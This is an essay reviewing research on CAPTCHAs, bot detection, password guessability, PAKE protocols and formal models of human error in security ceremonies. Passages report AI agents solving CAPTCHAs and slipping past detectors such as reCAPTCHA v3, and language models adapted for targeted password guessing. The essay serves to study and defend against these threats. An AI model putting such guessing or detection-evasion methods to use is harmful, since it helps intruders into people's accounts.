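Attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so a CAPTCHA's security depends on the price of a solution. At the 2013 rate of $1 per thousand solutions, a CAPTCHA deters only abuse that earns less than a tenth of a cent per account, although newer and longer puzzles presumably cost more to solve. If a million honest users each spent ten seconds on such a test, they would lose about 2,800 hours in total.

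Workers were also much cheaper than the first capable agents. In Open CaptchaWorld, the run with o3 cost $66.40. Even if that covered all 225 puzzles, it comes to about 30 cents per puzzle, or 300 times the price of a human solution, and o3 got most of its puzzles wrong. Many solving services now combine AI with paid people, according to an April 2026 study from the bot-defence industry quoted in *Problems*, an anonymous web page about proving personhood.

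Sellers of CAPTCHAs now defend them partly on grounds of cost. hCaptcha (2026), which runs one of the larger services, acknowledges that AI has become better at solving the tests but argues that they still slow attackers down and make each attack more expensive. This claim is more modest than the one made in 2003, because it requires only that passing cost an attacker more than the account is worth, whether or not people are better than programs at anything. It is plausible, but hCaptcha sells CAPTCHAs and supports the claim with its own attack data.

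### Scores that outsiders can't check

Google responded to better programs by no longer relying on the puzzle. United Nations University traces how reCAPTCHA, which Google bought in 2009, went from distorted text to grids of pictures and then to reCAPTCHA v3, which shows the visitor no challenge. Version 3 records the visitor's mouse movements and calculates a probability that the visitor is human. According to Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, Google claims that the system also analyses typing and browsing history.

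Scoring users on their movements works only while the scoring rule stays secret, so it abandons the "Public" in CAPTCHA, the requirement that a test stay secure even if attackers know how it works. An attacker who knew which movements earn a high score could try to write a program that produces them, and there is no reduction showing that writing one would require solving a hard AI problem.

Behavioural scoring also changes the assumption about people, since it requires them to be typical rather than able to solve a puzzle. Someone who moves a mouse in an unusual way, or whose browser hides her history, may get a low score without having done anything wrong. Searles and colleagues visited each website in their survey a second time through Tor, a network that conceals a visitor's location, because of anecdotal reports that Tor users get more and harder CAPTCHAs. A visitor turned away for a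 low score may never learn why, whereas one who fails a puzzle knows it and can try again.

Failures to detect machines are also hard to see. Fortune (2026) points out that bot detectors can count only traffic that is labeled as automated or matches a known signature. Agents that use a browser much as a person does may do neither, so a website that detects few bots may have few bots, or many that its detector misclassifies as people.

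Much of the testing comes from companies that sell competing detectors. Roundtable found that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's Operator agent when the agent used a real browser. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five invisible detectors, including reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Cloudflare's Turnstile and Roundtable's own product, and reported significant differences between them. Roundtable chose the agents, ran the tests and sells one of the five products, so its ranking needs independent confirmation. The finding about Operator is easier to believe because anyone with access to both systems could check it.

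Cloudflare's Turnstile, launched in 2022, shows how far CAPTCHAs have moved from the original idea. United Nations University describes it as a set of small computing tasks that the visitor's browser completes in the background. These tasks increase the computing needed to send a million requests, but they don't test whether the visitor is human, because the person takes no part in them.

Website operators are also less sure which visitors they want to keep out. The 2003 definition divides visitors into people, who should pass, and programs, which should fail. When a customer sends an agent to book her a flight, the visitor is a program acting for a person. Fortune reports that about a quarter of developers now design their APIs mainly for agents, and that more than half worry about agents getting in without permission. Even if a test correctly identified every program, these developers would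 still have to decide which programs to admit.

### Credentials in place of tests

If no test reliably separates people from programs, a website could ask users for proof from an organisation that has already checked them. In a personhood credential scheme, the organisation verifies once that an applicant is a real person and issues a digital credential, which the holder can show to websites without revealing who they are. According to supporters quoted in *Problems*, CAPTCHAs are "inadequate against sophisticated AI" and strict identity checks are too intrusive for many purposes.

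Such a scheme doesn't depend on human skill, but it does assume that the issuer can recognise a person and notice when the same person applies twice. An issuer that enrols people online may be no better at this than a CAPTCHA because, according to *Problems*, AI can now pass checks that ask for an identity document and a selfie. In-person checks would be harder to fool, but would exclude anyone who can't get to an office.

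The scheme also assumes that people will not share their credentials. Someone who solves a thousand CAPTCHAs for a dollar might well rent out a credential for more than that, and someone who gives one to an AI agent to save time may see no harm in it. A website could limit the damage by allowing each credential only a few accounts. An attacker would then need to recruit a new person for every few accounts, whereas one worker at a CAPTCHA farm can open thousands. How much this helps depends on what people would charge for the use of their credentials, and researchers would have to offer to pay them to find out.

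## The passwords people choose

Passing a CAPTCHA shows only that a user is human. To identify themselves, most people still type a password they chose. Cryptographers have designed protocols that protect even a weak password from eavesdroppers, and have proved a limit on an attacker's chance of guessing it. The usual form of this limit assumes that people pick their passwords at random.

### From a weak password to a strong key

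Suppose a customer used her password as the secret key in an ordinary challenge-response login. An eavesdropper could record one challenge and its answer, then compute the answer for each common password on his own computer until one matched. Neither party would notice this offline guessing attack, and locking the account would not stop it.

Password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) prevents the attack. Two parties who share only a weak password end up with a long random key, which they use to encrypt the rest of their conversation. Steven Bellovin and Michael Merritt published the first such protocol, Encrypted Key Exchange, in 1992. Christian, Gadwalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols*, describe its steps:

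1. The user's computer creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It encrypts the public key with the password and sends the result with the username.
2. The server decrypts the public key, picks a random session key, encrypts it with both the public key and the password, and sends it back.
3. The user's computer removes both layers of encryption, so both sides now hold the session key.
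4. Each side sends the other a random challenge encrypted with the session key, and checks the reply.

An eavesdropper who tries a wrong password on the first message gets a string that looks as much like a public key as the string the right password would give. The second message doesn't help her, because she needs the private key to remove its other layer of encryption. To test a guess, she has to pose as one of the parties, use the guessed password, and see whether step 4 succeeds, so each session tests one password.

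If there are N equally likely passwords, an attacker who makes q guesses succeeds with probability q/N. The security theorems for PAKE protocols state that no efficient attacker does better than q/N + ε, where ε is the negligible chance of breaking the underlying cryptography. With a million possible passwords and a limit of ten guesses, the attacker has one chance in 100,000.

The assumption about users is that each one picks a password from the dictionary at random and independently of the others. This is true when a computer draws the password, and may be nearly true of passwords computed from a secret mapping, but most people choose their own. Canetti, Halevi and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Universally Composable Password-Based Key Exchange* that such assumptions "rarely hold in practice". Some designers have answered that they assume equal likelihood only to simplify the presentation,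 and that their proofs extend to other distributions. Extending them still requires replacing q/N as the bound on an attacker's success, and the new value can only come from data about people.

### Seventy million passwords

Bonneau's *The science of guessing* was the largest study of user-chosen passwords of its time. Over 48 hours in May 2011, a program placed in front of Yahoo!'s login servers counted the passwords of 69,301,337 users. It scrambled each password with a secret random value, which the researchers destroyed before the analysis. Bonneau could therefore see how many people shared a password but not what the password was.

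The average number of guesses needed per account is a poor measure of how hard passwords are to guess. In a leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou, more than twenty users appeared to have random 128-bit strings as passwords. Those users alone raise the average to at least 2^106 guesses, although real attackers would skip them.

Bonneau measured the success of an attacker who breaks into only some accounts. Let p1 be the share of users with the most popular password, p2 the share with the next, and so on. An attacker who tries the q most popular passwords on every account opens a share λ = p1 + p2 + … + pq. The same number of guesses would open the same share if users chose uniformly at random from q/λ passwords, so the difficulty in bits is log2(q/λ).

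Against an attacker limited to ten guesses per account, the Yahoo! passwords provided 9.1 bits of security. They were as weak as passwords chosen at random from a list of about 550, and ten guesses would open 1.8% of accounts. Bonneau's rule of thumb, 10 bits and "around 1%" of accounts, is slightly too optimistic, since the most popular password alone belonged to 1.08% of users. Against an attacker who guesses offline until half the accounts are open, the same passwords provided 21.6 bits, equivalent to random choices from a list of about three million, so no single value of N makes the formula q/N right for both attackers.

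The result also held across very different groups of users. Bonneau compared groups by age, language, account history and other traits, and their resistance to ten guesses ranged from 7.5 to 10.9 bits. Ten guesses would open about 5.5% of accounts in the weakest group and 0.5% in the strongest. Users who had stored a payment card chose the weakest passwords less often, but did no better than average against offline guessing. People who had signed up through a form with a six-character minimum and a graphical strength indicator were no safer against ten guesses than those whose form had neither, and their passwords were only about one bit stronger against offline guessing. Neither feature seems to have helped much. But these users faced few restrictions on their choice, and Bonneau acknowledges that a stricter policy might have produced much stronger passwords.

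### A curve in place of the dictionary

Under Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies well, an item's frequency falls as a power of its rank. *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices* (Malone and Maher, 2011) tested the law on passwords from four leaks, apparently for the first time. According to *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (Blocki, Harsha and Zhou), Ding Wang and colleagues later found a good fit after leaving out rare passwords. Wang and a coauthor then fitted a curve to the cumulative share of accounts instead, which let them keep the whole list. The q most popular passwords cover a share of roughly y·q^r of the accounts, where y and r are constants for each website. That share is also the attacker's chance of success after q guesses, so y·q^r can replace q/N in the theorem.

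For Dodonew, a Chinese gaming and shopping website whose passwords leaked, y is 0.0194 and r is 0.2119. The site had about ten million different passwords.

| | 10 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| All passwords equally likely | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Zipf curve | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Leaked list | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Assuming that all passwords are equally likely understates an attacker's chance of guessing one by a factor of more than 30,000 at ten guesses and more than 5,000 at a hundred, while the curve gives nearly the right chance.

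The curve is less accurate elsewhere. With the constants that Blocki and colleagues list for Yahoo!, it gives a success rate of 3.5% after ten guesses, about twice the 1.8% that Bonneau's measurement implies. It gives 5.8% instead of 2.1% for RockYou, and 2.0% instead of 1.1% for the game Battlefield Heroes. These errors are on the cautious side because they overstate the danger.

The constants also depend on how much data the researcher has. When Blocki and colleagues fitted the curve to random samples of the Yahoo! data, the implied chance of guessing a password within ten tries rose from 1.8% with 15 million accounts to 3.1% with 60 million and 3.5% with the full data set, even though the true share of accounts using the ten most popular passwords hardly changes with the size of a random sample. They judged that the fit eventually settles, but it was still changing at the largest sizes.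 The curve is therefore a good guide to the order of magnitude, but a website that can count its most popular passwords is better off using the counts.

A simpler bound is the number of guesses times the share of users with the most popular password. It always holds, but for Yahoo! it gives 10.8% after ten guesses and passes 100% after 93. It becomes useful if the website stops any password from becoming popular. Malone and Maher described a technique that sometimes asks a user to choose again, with a probability designed to even out the distribution of passwords. If no password belonged to more than one user in 16,384, ten guesses would open at most 0.06% of accounts. However, users would have to think of and remember another password if the website refused their first choice.

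### A proof for any way of choosing

Canetti and colleagues instead removed the distribution of passwords from the theorem. Their definition compares a real protocol with an imaginary trusted service. The two parties give the service their passwords, and if these match, both receive the same random key. In each session, the attacker may submit one guess against each party. If the guess is right, he can choose that party's key. If it is wrong, the parties get unrelated random keys, which they can't use to talk to each other. A protocol is secure if no efficient program can distinguish it from the service.

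The environment, a program that stands for everything else on the network, also supplies the passwords. If the service drew them from a fixed dictionary instead, the definition would again assume something about how people choose passwords. Because the environment can be any efficient program, the proof covers users who all choose 123456, reuse a password with small changes, mistype it, or have partly leaked it elsewhere. In each case, the attacker's chance of breaking the protocol is at most negligibly higher than his chance of guessing the password, given what he already knows.

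Because of this generality, the protocol of Canetti and colleagues needs a common reference string, which a trusted party generates in advance and everyone can read. They proved that no protocol can meet the definition without some trusted setup of this sort.

The theorem no longer depends on how people choose passwords, but it also doesn't give a numerical measure of security. Working out how safe a particular website is still requires an estimate of how guessable its users' passwords are. If Yahoo! had used such a protocol in 2011, an attacker allowed ten guesses per account could still have broken into 1.8% of accounts.

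The definition also doesn't specify how many guesses the attacker gets. Websites usually limit guesses by counting failed logins, but Christian and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid this limit by posing as the server. He diverts a user's login attempt to his own machine and runs the protocol with a guessed password. If the guess is wrong, the user sees a failed login, assumes she mistyped, and tries again, which gives the attacker another guess. These attempts never reach the real server, so it cannot count them. An attacker who diverted a million logins and tried the most popular Yahoo! password once on each would open about 10,800 accounts.

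Two recent protocols, OPAQUE and Owl, have universally composable proofs and are still open to this attack. The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, because the definition of Canetti and colleagues lets the attacker guess against either party, but it does undermine the assumption that a lockout on the server keeps q small. Home WPA3 wireless networks are especially exposed because every device shares one password, so each phone, printer and television that tries to connect gives the attacker another guess. Christian and colleagues used automated checking tools to find the weakness in five protocols and did not attempt the attack on real users. They recommend that the server also prove its identity with a digital signature, although designers have often promoted PAKE as a way to avoid the certificates that such signatures usually need.

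A thief who copies the server's password file can guess offline, where login limits don't apply. Blocki and colleagues modelled a thief who keeps guessing as long as the next guess is expected to earn more than it costs. Using their curve for Yahoo! passwords, they found that the thief cracks every password if each is worth more than 22.5 million times the cost of one guess. The password manager LastPass slowed guessing by repeating a scrambling step 100,000 times. Blocki and colleagues estimated that a guess then costs about $0.0000000007, so the thief would crack every password if each were worth more than 1.6 cents, and Yahoo! passwords sold for $0.70 to $1.20.

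This calculation is weakest for rare passwords. In Bonneau's sample, 42.5% of users had a password that nobody else had, so the data can't confirm that the curve still holds for them. Blocki and colleagues also estimated, without relying on the curve, that such a thief would crack at least 51% of the Yahoo! passwords.

### Programs that predict passwords

Counts of popular passwords don't help much with rare ones, so attackers and researchers use programs that learn how people construct passwords. A Markov model predicts each character from the few before it. A grammar-based model splits passwords into blocks of letters, digits and symbols. If 5% of passwords are four letters followed by two digits, 1% of four-letter blocks are "love", and 4% of two-digit blocks are "12", the model gives "love12" a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.04, or one in 50,000. Neural models also usually predict one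 character at a time, but they can use all the preceding characters. All three kinds of model can guess passwords that never appeared in the training data.

The same models can be used in a password strength meter, which estimates how soon an attacker would guess the password a user has just typed. Zhang, Hou and colleagues write in *EditPSM* that nearly every respectable web service now has some kind of meter. A meter built on such a model relies on its users choosing passwords the same way as the people in its training data.

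*MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of assumption by running six neural models on eight leaked password lists, allowing up to 500 million guesses. FLA, the first neural network built for guessing passwords, was the most successful on average. The table shows the percentage of passwords it guessed on lists from an American gaming website, a Russian mail service and a Chinese shopping website.

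| Training list | RockYou | Mail.ru | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockYou | 60.5% | 30.1% | 18.7% |
| Mail.ru | 27.0% | 55.0% | 16.4% |
| Taobao | 23.8% | 20.9% | 45.5% |

Corrias and colleagues describe the models' ability to generalise as strong. After training on American passwords from RockYou, the models guess nearly a fifth of the Chinese passwords from Taobao, which is impressive, but a model trained on Taobao guesses more than twice as many. A meter based on RockYou would therefore wrongly rate at least 27% of Taobao's passwords as safe, because an attacker with local data could guess them within the same number of guesses.

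Bonneau found losses of a similar size for attackers who make only 1,000 guesses. The worst came from trying Vietnamese speakers' favourite passwords on French speakers' accounts, which opened 2.1% of them instead of 10.0%. A single worldwide list did much better, losing at most a factor of 2.2 against any group.

*MAYA* removes duplicates from its test lists, so its percentages are shares of distinct passwords. An attacker would open a larger share of accounts, because many people use the same easily guessed passwords. The comparison covers differences between countries and websites, but the leaks date from 2009 to 2016, so it can't show how well the models predict what people choose now.

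Newer models try to use knowledge from outside password leaks. *KAPG* (2025) adds such knowledge to its guessing and includes tests in which the training and target passwords come from different websites, as they often would in a real attack. *PassGPT+* (2026) starts from a pretrained language model, on the reasoning that models trained only on leaks may miss the logic behind people's choices. Its benchmark is RockYou, a 17-year-old leak at the time.

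### Attackers who know the target

An attacker who knows something about the victim needs far fewer guesses. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang adapted language models to use personal details and guessed the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of ordinary users within 100 tries. By comparison, the hundred most popular passwords opened only 5.6% of accounts in the Dodonew dataset. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that a language model could also collect the personal details the attacker needs, for example by searching a victim's social media, but does not measure how well this would work.

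An attacker can use a person's old password to guess their other passwords. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) cites studies in which 20% to 59% of users reused a password exactly, and 21% to 33% altered an existing one slightly. Earlier guessing programs learned mainly small edits, such as changing "Shark0301" to "shark03". Li and Wang's program also looks up how other people changed similar passwords, which helps it find less obvious changes, such as "Shark0301" to "Bear03".

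They tested it on pairs of different passwords belonging to the same person. Given one password, the program found the other within 100 guesses for 25.4% of common users and 10.3% of "security-savvy" users. An attacker who also tried the known password unchanged would get into the accounts of everyone who reuses it exactly. If 20% to 59% of people do, and the 25.4% rate holds for the rest, the attacker would get into 40% to 69% of accounts.

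Even a little information about a password helps an attacker guess it. *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (Zou, Wang and Duan, 2026) studies attackers who have learned a password's length or some of its characters by looking over the user's shoulder, examining smudges on a screen or listening to keystrokes.

The proof of Canetti and colleagues covers all these attackers because it compares the protocol with guessing by someone who has the same information. A meter that considers only how common a password is might rate "Bear03" the same for everyone, although the password is much weaker for a user whose "Shark0301" has leaked. Zhang and colleagues built their meter on a model of password reuse, which addresses part of this problem. A website's operator seldom knows which of a user's other passwords have leaked, or what an attacker could learn about her online.

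## Proofs that allow for human mistakes

Canetti and colleagues' theorem holds however people choose their passwords, but it doesn't help a user who types hers into a fake page. Ellison wanted the analysis of a security ceremony to cover such steps. "Design a great protocol, prove it secure; add a user, it's insecure", he said in a talk at the 2005 Crypto conference, as reported by Hughes (2005).

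### The user as a well-behaved program

*X-Men* (Sempreboni and Viganò, 2020) uses the term "black&white" for the usual way of modelling users, in which the attacker may do anything within his power and everyone else, human or computer, follows the specification exactly. *Secure End-to-End Communication in Remote Internet Voting* (Schläpfer, 2016) points out that real users may depart from the protocol by accident, for example by not checking the details of a transaction, often because they have misunderstood what to do.

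By 2012, Carlos and colleagues had begun to build a formal language for ceremonies, with separate events for a computer displaying something to a person, a person typing something in, and one person telling another. They had proved more than 80 lemmas about these definitions but had not yet used the language to analyse a ceremony. Other researchers had modelled mistakes at the interface of a single machine. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) presented the first formal model of human error for security protocols, in which any number of people and computers can take part.

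### Perfect cryptography and a search for attacks

Basin and colleagues used the symbolic model, which goes back to Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. It assumes perfect encryption, so anyone with the key can decrypt a message and no one else learns anything about its contents. An active adversary controls the whole network and can send any message he can construct from what he has learned. The model can limit his control over some channels. He can read an authentic channel but not change what it carries, write to a confidential channel but not read it, and neither read nor write to a secure channel.

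Proofs in this model establish whether a protocol has any possible run in which the adversary succeeds. Unlike the reductions in earlier sections, they involve no small probability ε and no hard mathematical problem.

A program called Tamarin automates the search. The analyst describes each step of the protocol as a transition that needs certain facts and produces others. For example, if the phone has received a challenge, it can send an answer. She also states the security goal as a condition that every run must meet. As *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) explains, the result is either a proof that covers any number of participants or a counterexample, which is an attack on the protocol. The search can also run on without reaching either result. Researchers have used Tamarin to analyse the 5G mobile standard, the EMV payment-card standard and TLS 1.3.

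### A user who will do anything

Basin and colleagues define a human error as any departure from the protocol, for any reason. A user who never makes one is infallible. An analyst can allow for errors either by starting with an infallible user and adding particular slips, such as skipping a check, or by starting with a user who may do anything and adding rules that she never breaks. Basin and colleagues chose the second approach because most users of a bank's website have never learned the steps of its protocol.

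The starting point is the untrained human, who may follow any instruction, including the adversary's. She can make up a new value, send anything she knows to anyone over any channel, or accept and remember anything anyone sends her. She can't encrypt or decrypt without a computer. No protocol can protect a secret she knows, because the adversary can ask her for it. The adversary can also enlist any number of other untrained people to help attack her.

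A rule-based human is an untrained human who always obeys certain rules. Each item she knows carries a label, such as "password", and the rules refer to these labels. Tamarin leaves out every run in which she breaks a rule. Basin and colleagues defined four kinds:

| Rule | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NoTell | Never sends this kind of information to anyone | Keeping a private key secret |
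| NoTellExcept | Sends it only to one named party, over a channel that outsiders can't read | Typing a password only on her own device |
| NoGet | Rejects any message that contains this kind of information | Ignoring links to software updates |
| ICompare | Compares this kind of information with what she already knew, and ignores the message if they differ | Checking a displayed payment against her own note of it |

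All four rules apply at all times, not just at a particular step of a particular protocol, so a bank could teach them as general advice.

### A password typed in the wrong place

The main test case was MP-Auth, a protocol by Mohammad Mannan and Paul van Oorschot for logging in from a computer that may be infected. The user has a phone that already holds the server's public key. Basin and colleagues assume that the phone is free of malware and that only she can use it. An earlier security proof had treated the user and her phone as a single party, so it couldn't cover mistakes in the interaction between them.

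A login goes as follows:

1. The user enters the server's name on the computer, which contacts the server.
2. The server sends its identity and a random number through the computer to the phone.
3. The phone displays the server's identity. If it is the one she wants, she types her username and password on the phone.
4. The phone picks a second random number and encrypts it with the server's public key. It encrypts the username and password with a key computed from both random numbers. The computer passes all this on.
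5. The server proves that it could decrypt the message, and the phone displays "success".

The infected computer handles only the encrypted password. For an infallible human, Tamarin proved entity authentication, which means that whenever the server accepts a login, the user has done something since the server began its part.

Tamarin found an attack that works against an untrained human. She types her password on the infected computer, perhaps because a window asks for it. The adversary can then choose the second random number himself and use the server's public key to produce everything the phone would have sent. This lets him log in without the phone.

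The login is secure again if the user follows the rule NoTellExcept, which here means typing the password only on the phone. She doesn't need to know anything else about the protocol. She could even skip checking the server's identity in step 3, because the phone encrypts for the genuine server whatever the screen shows. The proof therefore doesn't need to assume that she performs every step correctly.

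The advice is harder to follow in practice than in the model. In the model, the user never mistakes another device for her own, and a password keeps its label, so the adversary can't get it by calling it a "security code".

### Copying a code without reading the payment

After logging in, the user can enter a payment on the computer, which passes it to the server. The server encrypts the details and sends them back through the computer to the phone, which displays them. If they are right, she presses OK. Basin and colleagues wanted message authentication, which means that the server accepts a payment from the user only if she has sent it. They assumed that she had obeyed the password rule during the login.

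An infallible human is safe, but an untrained human can approve the wrong payment. The computer can send the server a different payment from the one she intended, and although the phone correctly displays the false details, she presses OK without looking.

None of the four rules can prevent this, alone or together. In the attack, the user only sends "OK" to her own phone. She never takes in the displayed message, so she breaks neither NoGet nor ICompare, which apply only to messages she receives. She reveals nothing, so the other two rules could stop her only by forbidding her to send "OK" to the phone, and then she could never confirm a genuine payment either.

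A rule such as "press OK only if the phone has just shown you your own payment" would work, but Basin and colleagues limited themselves to rules that don't refer to a particular step. The negative result therefore applies to their four rules, but not to every instruction a bank might give.

In a revised protocol, the phone displays a new random code beside the payment, and the user has to type in the code instead of pressing OK. She can no longer confirm a payment without looking at the screen, but Tamarin still found an attack. An untrained human reads the code, types it in and ignores the false payment details next to it. Typing in the code proves only that she has seen the code, while security depends on her checking the payment details.

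However, the code makes the ICompare rule effective. To get the code, the user has to receive the message that contains the payment. If she obeys ICompare, she then compares the payment with her own note of it and ignores the whole message if they differ. Tamarin proved this version secure for a user who obeys that one rule, though neither the redesign nor the rule is enough on its own.

On a real screen the two parts of the message are separate, and a hurried user can copy six digits without reading the line above them. The proof also assumes that her note records the payment she really wants to make. If a criminal has sent her a forged invoice, the details on the phone will match her note and the comparison will succeed.

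### Six ways to log in with a phone

Basin and colleagues also compared MP-Auth with five other protocols that use a phone to authenticate a user at a computer that may be infected. Most handled only logins, so the researchers added a message, such as a payment, to each protocol where they could. The table's last two columns give the least reliable kind of user for whom Tamarin proved each property.

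| Protocol | What the user does | Server knows that the user took part | Server knows that the message is hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronto | Scans a coded picture on the computer with her phone and types in the one-time password it displays | Untrained | Compares messages |
| Google 2-Step | Types her password and a code from a text message | Untrained | Compares messages |
| One-time password by text | Types in the one-time password | Untrained | Compares messages |
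| MP-Auth | Types her password on the phone | Types password only on the phone | Compares messages and has to copy a code |
| Phoolproof | Picks the server on her phone, then types her password on the computer | None | Untrained |
| Sound-Proof | Types her password while phone and computer record the noise in the room | None | None |

Phoolproof is the only one of these protocols that authenticates messages for an untrained human. In the version that Basin and colleagues analysed, the user enters both the server's name and the message on her phone. The phone signs the message together with the server's challenge, and only then passes it to the infected computer. If the computer changes the message, the signature no longer matches. In Cronto, Google 2-Step and the text-message protocol, the user gives the message to the computer first and has to check later that the right one reached the server,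 a step that she may skip and that Phoolproof does not require.

The result depends on how the researchers defined message authentication. The server must accept only messages that the user sent, whatever her reason for sending them. An untrained human will enter a fraudster's account number on her phone if he asks her to, and the resulting message counts as authentic. A signature cannot prevent this, so Phoolproof protects the user from an infected computer but not from someone who persuades her to send a message.

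A similar warning applies to the success of three protocols in the third column. The server can be sure that the user took part because somebody had to read the code from her phone. But she also took part if she read the code to a caller who claimed to work for the bank, and that caller can then log in.

Phoolproof and Sound-Proof fail in the same column even for an infallible human. With Phoolproof, the infected computer can store the user's password from an earlier login and supply it later, so she may have done nothing since the server began its part. Her phone still has to sign the server's new challenge, which makes this failure less serious. Tamarin proved for both protocols that the phone took part. Sound-Proof can't authenticate messages because the user gives everything to the infected computer and the phone only compares recordings. An earlier theorem by Basin, Radomirović and Michael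 Schläpfer shows that message authentication is impossible with this arrangement of channels, even for an infallible human.

Joseph Bonneau and colleagues compared five of the six in 2012 and gave Cronto and Phoolproof the same rating in every security category. Once the analysis allows for human error, Cronto is better at showing that the user herself is present, and Phoolproof is better at protecting what she sends.

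### Customers who cheat

Users can also break the rules on purpose. Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann, in *Modelling Human Threats in Socio-Technical Systems*, studied the machines in Danish supermarkets that take back empty bottles and print a voucher, which a cashier exchanges for money. They had no access to the design documents and worked out the procedures from the outside.

People in their model can follow the procedure honestly, but they can also behave in four other ways. A "chatty" person reveals information, such as what is printed on a voucher, and a "cocky" one gives away objects. A receipt forger prints a receipt from known information, which requires little more than a thermal printer, and an object forger makes other objects in the same way. Fraud can occur without people planning it together. For example, one customer may innocently show a voucher to another, who may then print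 a copy.

The four behaviours can occur in 16 combinations, including none and all four. Each behaviour only adds to what people can do, so a system that withstands a combination also withstands every smaller one contained in it. The combinations form a lattice, with all four behaviours at the top. If a security property fails with all four allowed, the analyst searches the lattice for the largest combinations under which it still holds. She then knows which kinds of cheating the shop has to prevent by other means.

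The system at Netto was somewhat stronger than the one at Kvickly and Coop, but with both, a cashier could pay out on a voucher when the customer hadn't returned a bottle, or when nobody had bought one. A variant with an electronic receipt met all the properties, assuming nobody can forge the receipt.

### Slips instead of rules

Basin and colleagues start with a user who may do anything, whereas Sempreboni and Viganò start with one who knows the procedure but makes particular mistakes. Sempreboni and Viganò's program, X-Men, takes a description of a ceremony and produces altered versions, called mutations, in which the user skips an action, sends a different message from the one expected, or does something extra. Tamarin then checks each version.

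Changing only the user's behaviour would reveal little. If the user skips a step, a machine that follows its specification may wait, and the run ends without harm. Real machines often do something else, because programmers add code for mistakes that the specification doesn't cover. X-Men therefore also alters the machines so that they respond to the user's mistake. Any attack it finds may be a false alarm, since the real machine might not respond that way, so somebody has to test the actual system.

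The main example was the Oyster card, which passengers on the London Underground touch on a reader when they enter and leave. The entrance gate writes its identity on the card, and the exit gate uses this to work out the fare. Sempreboni and Viganò described the procedure from their own experience as passengers. Their analysis found three ways to pay too much without any attacker:

- A passenger who forgets to touch in can be charged a maximum fare, which ranged from £8.00 to £19.80.
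- Someone who touches in with one card and out with another has made two incomplete journeys.
- A wallet with two cards in it may cause the gates to charge both.

Posters in the stations already warned passengers about these mistakes, so the analysis found only known problems. It also missed a problem covered by the posters, which is that passengers may forget to touch out. The search reported no violation in this case because the goals applied only to completed journeys, and a journey without a touch-out never ends. An automatic search can cover many mistakes quickly, but it can detect only the kinds of harm that the analyst has specified.

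Sempreboni and Viganò also used X-Men to rediscover a flaw in the sign-in service for Google Apps. Google's implementation had shortened a signed statement about the user, and a dishonest website could reuse the short version to pose as her elsewhere. X-Men generated 232 versions of the protocol with altered messages, including one with the shortened statement. To get this result, they had to treat the party that signs the statement, normally a server, as a person who makes mistakes. They also chose a case whose flaw other researchers had already published.

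### The virtual receptionist

Quamara and Viganò (2025), in *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, applied X-Men to a kiosk planned for the headquarters of the Italian postal company in Rome. An avatar driven by a large language model greets visitors. A guest shows the kiosk's camera the QR code from her invitation, then clicks a link sent to her by email. The kiosk then activates a second code that opens the turnstiles. The formal model covers only this exchange of codes and links, not what the avatar says.

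Quamara and Viganò added a fourth kind of slip, "disorder", in which the user does things in the wrong order. In one run, the guest scans her code again instead of clicking on the link, and the kiosk accepts the scan and sends another link. In another, she clicks on a link from a different booking, and the system may let her in under the wrong booking. A guest with two bookings who scans both codes may receive two links and be authenticated twice.

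The results need care because the text and the table of results disagree. According to the text, skipping a step violates none of the goals because it leaves the procedure unfinished, but the table lists attacks for five of the eight versions with skipped steps. The text also reports no attack when a guest shows the code for another booking, whereas the table lists two violated goals for that mistake. Designers would have to check each finding on the kiosk itself before changing anything.

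Quamara and Viganò call their study a pilot, but it involved no visitors. They present this as an advantage, since data on errors are probabilistic and a formal analysis covers every case in the model. As a result, though, nobody knows how often guests scan their codes twice.

They also assumed that the kiosk works as intended and that no attacker is present. *What Are the Threats?* (Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues, 2019) had introduced a method for charting all the threats to a ceremony, so that analysts can see which ones they have left out. The chart for the kiosk has four rows, since guest and kiosk can each behave normally or go wrong. The kiosk study analyses the row in which only the guest makes mistakes, so it does not cover a guest who scans the wrong code at a faulty kiosk.

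### Rules that nobody ever breaks

The rule-based human never misapplies a rule, which is unrealistic in a way that matters for security. Basin and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists' models allow for this kind of error and that theirs does not. They also write that most people don't fit neatly into either of their two approaches. A real user may know a few rules and some of the steps, and make mistakes with both. Combining the approaches would make the model more realistic but dramatically increase the number of possible runs.

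The modelled user also remembers everything she learns, exactly as she learned it, and ICompare depends on this. A real person who has to compare a long account number will need it on paper, and may check only the first few digits.

The model also leaves out guessing. The adversary either knows a secret or doesn't, so in the model a four-digit code is as safe as a 128-bit key. A proof that the MP-Auth login is secure therefore doesn't account for popular passwords, and the designer has to work out separately how many accounts an attacker could open by guessing.

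Since the results carry no probabilities, a proof for a rule-based human can't be used to work out how much security is lost when she forgets the rule. A bank could estimate the loss by adding its own figure for how often customers forget. Suppose that they fail to compare one payment in twenty. If malware alters a hundred payments, about five will go through, and the theorem covers the other 95. The estimate is only as accurate as the one-in-twenty figure, which has to come from observing people whose payments have actually been altered. A survey of what customers say they do would be a poor substitute.

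An attack on an untrained human is limited evidence. It shows that the protocol permits a harmful mistake, but people might rarely make that mistake. A proof for an untrained human is much stronger because it holds whatever the user does. It still needs assumptions about the user's phone, and it covers only the property that the analyst defined.

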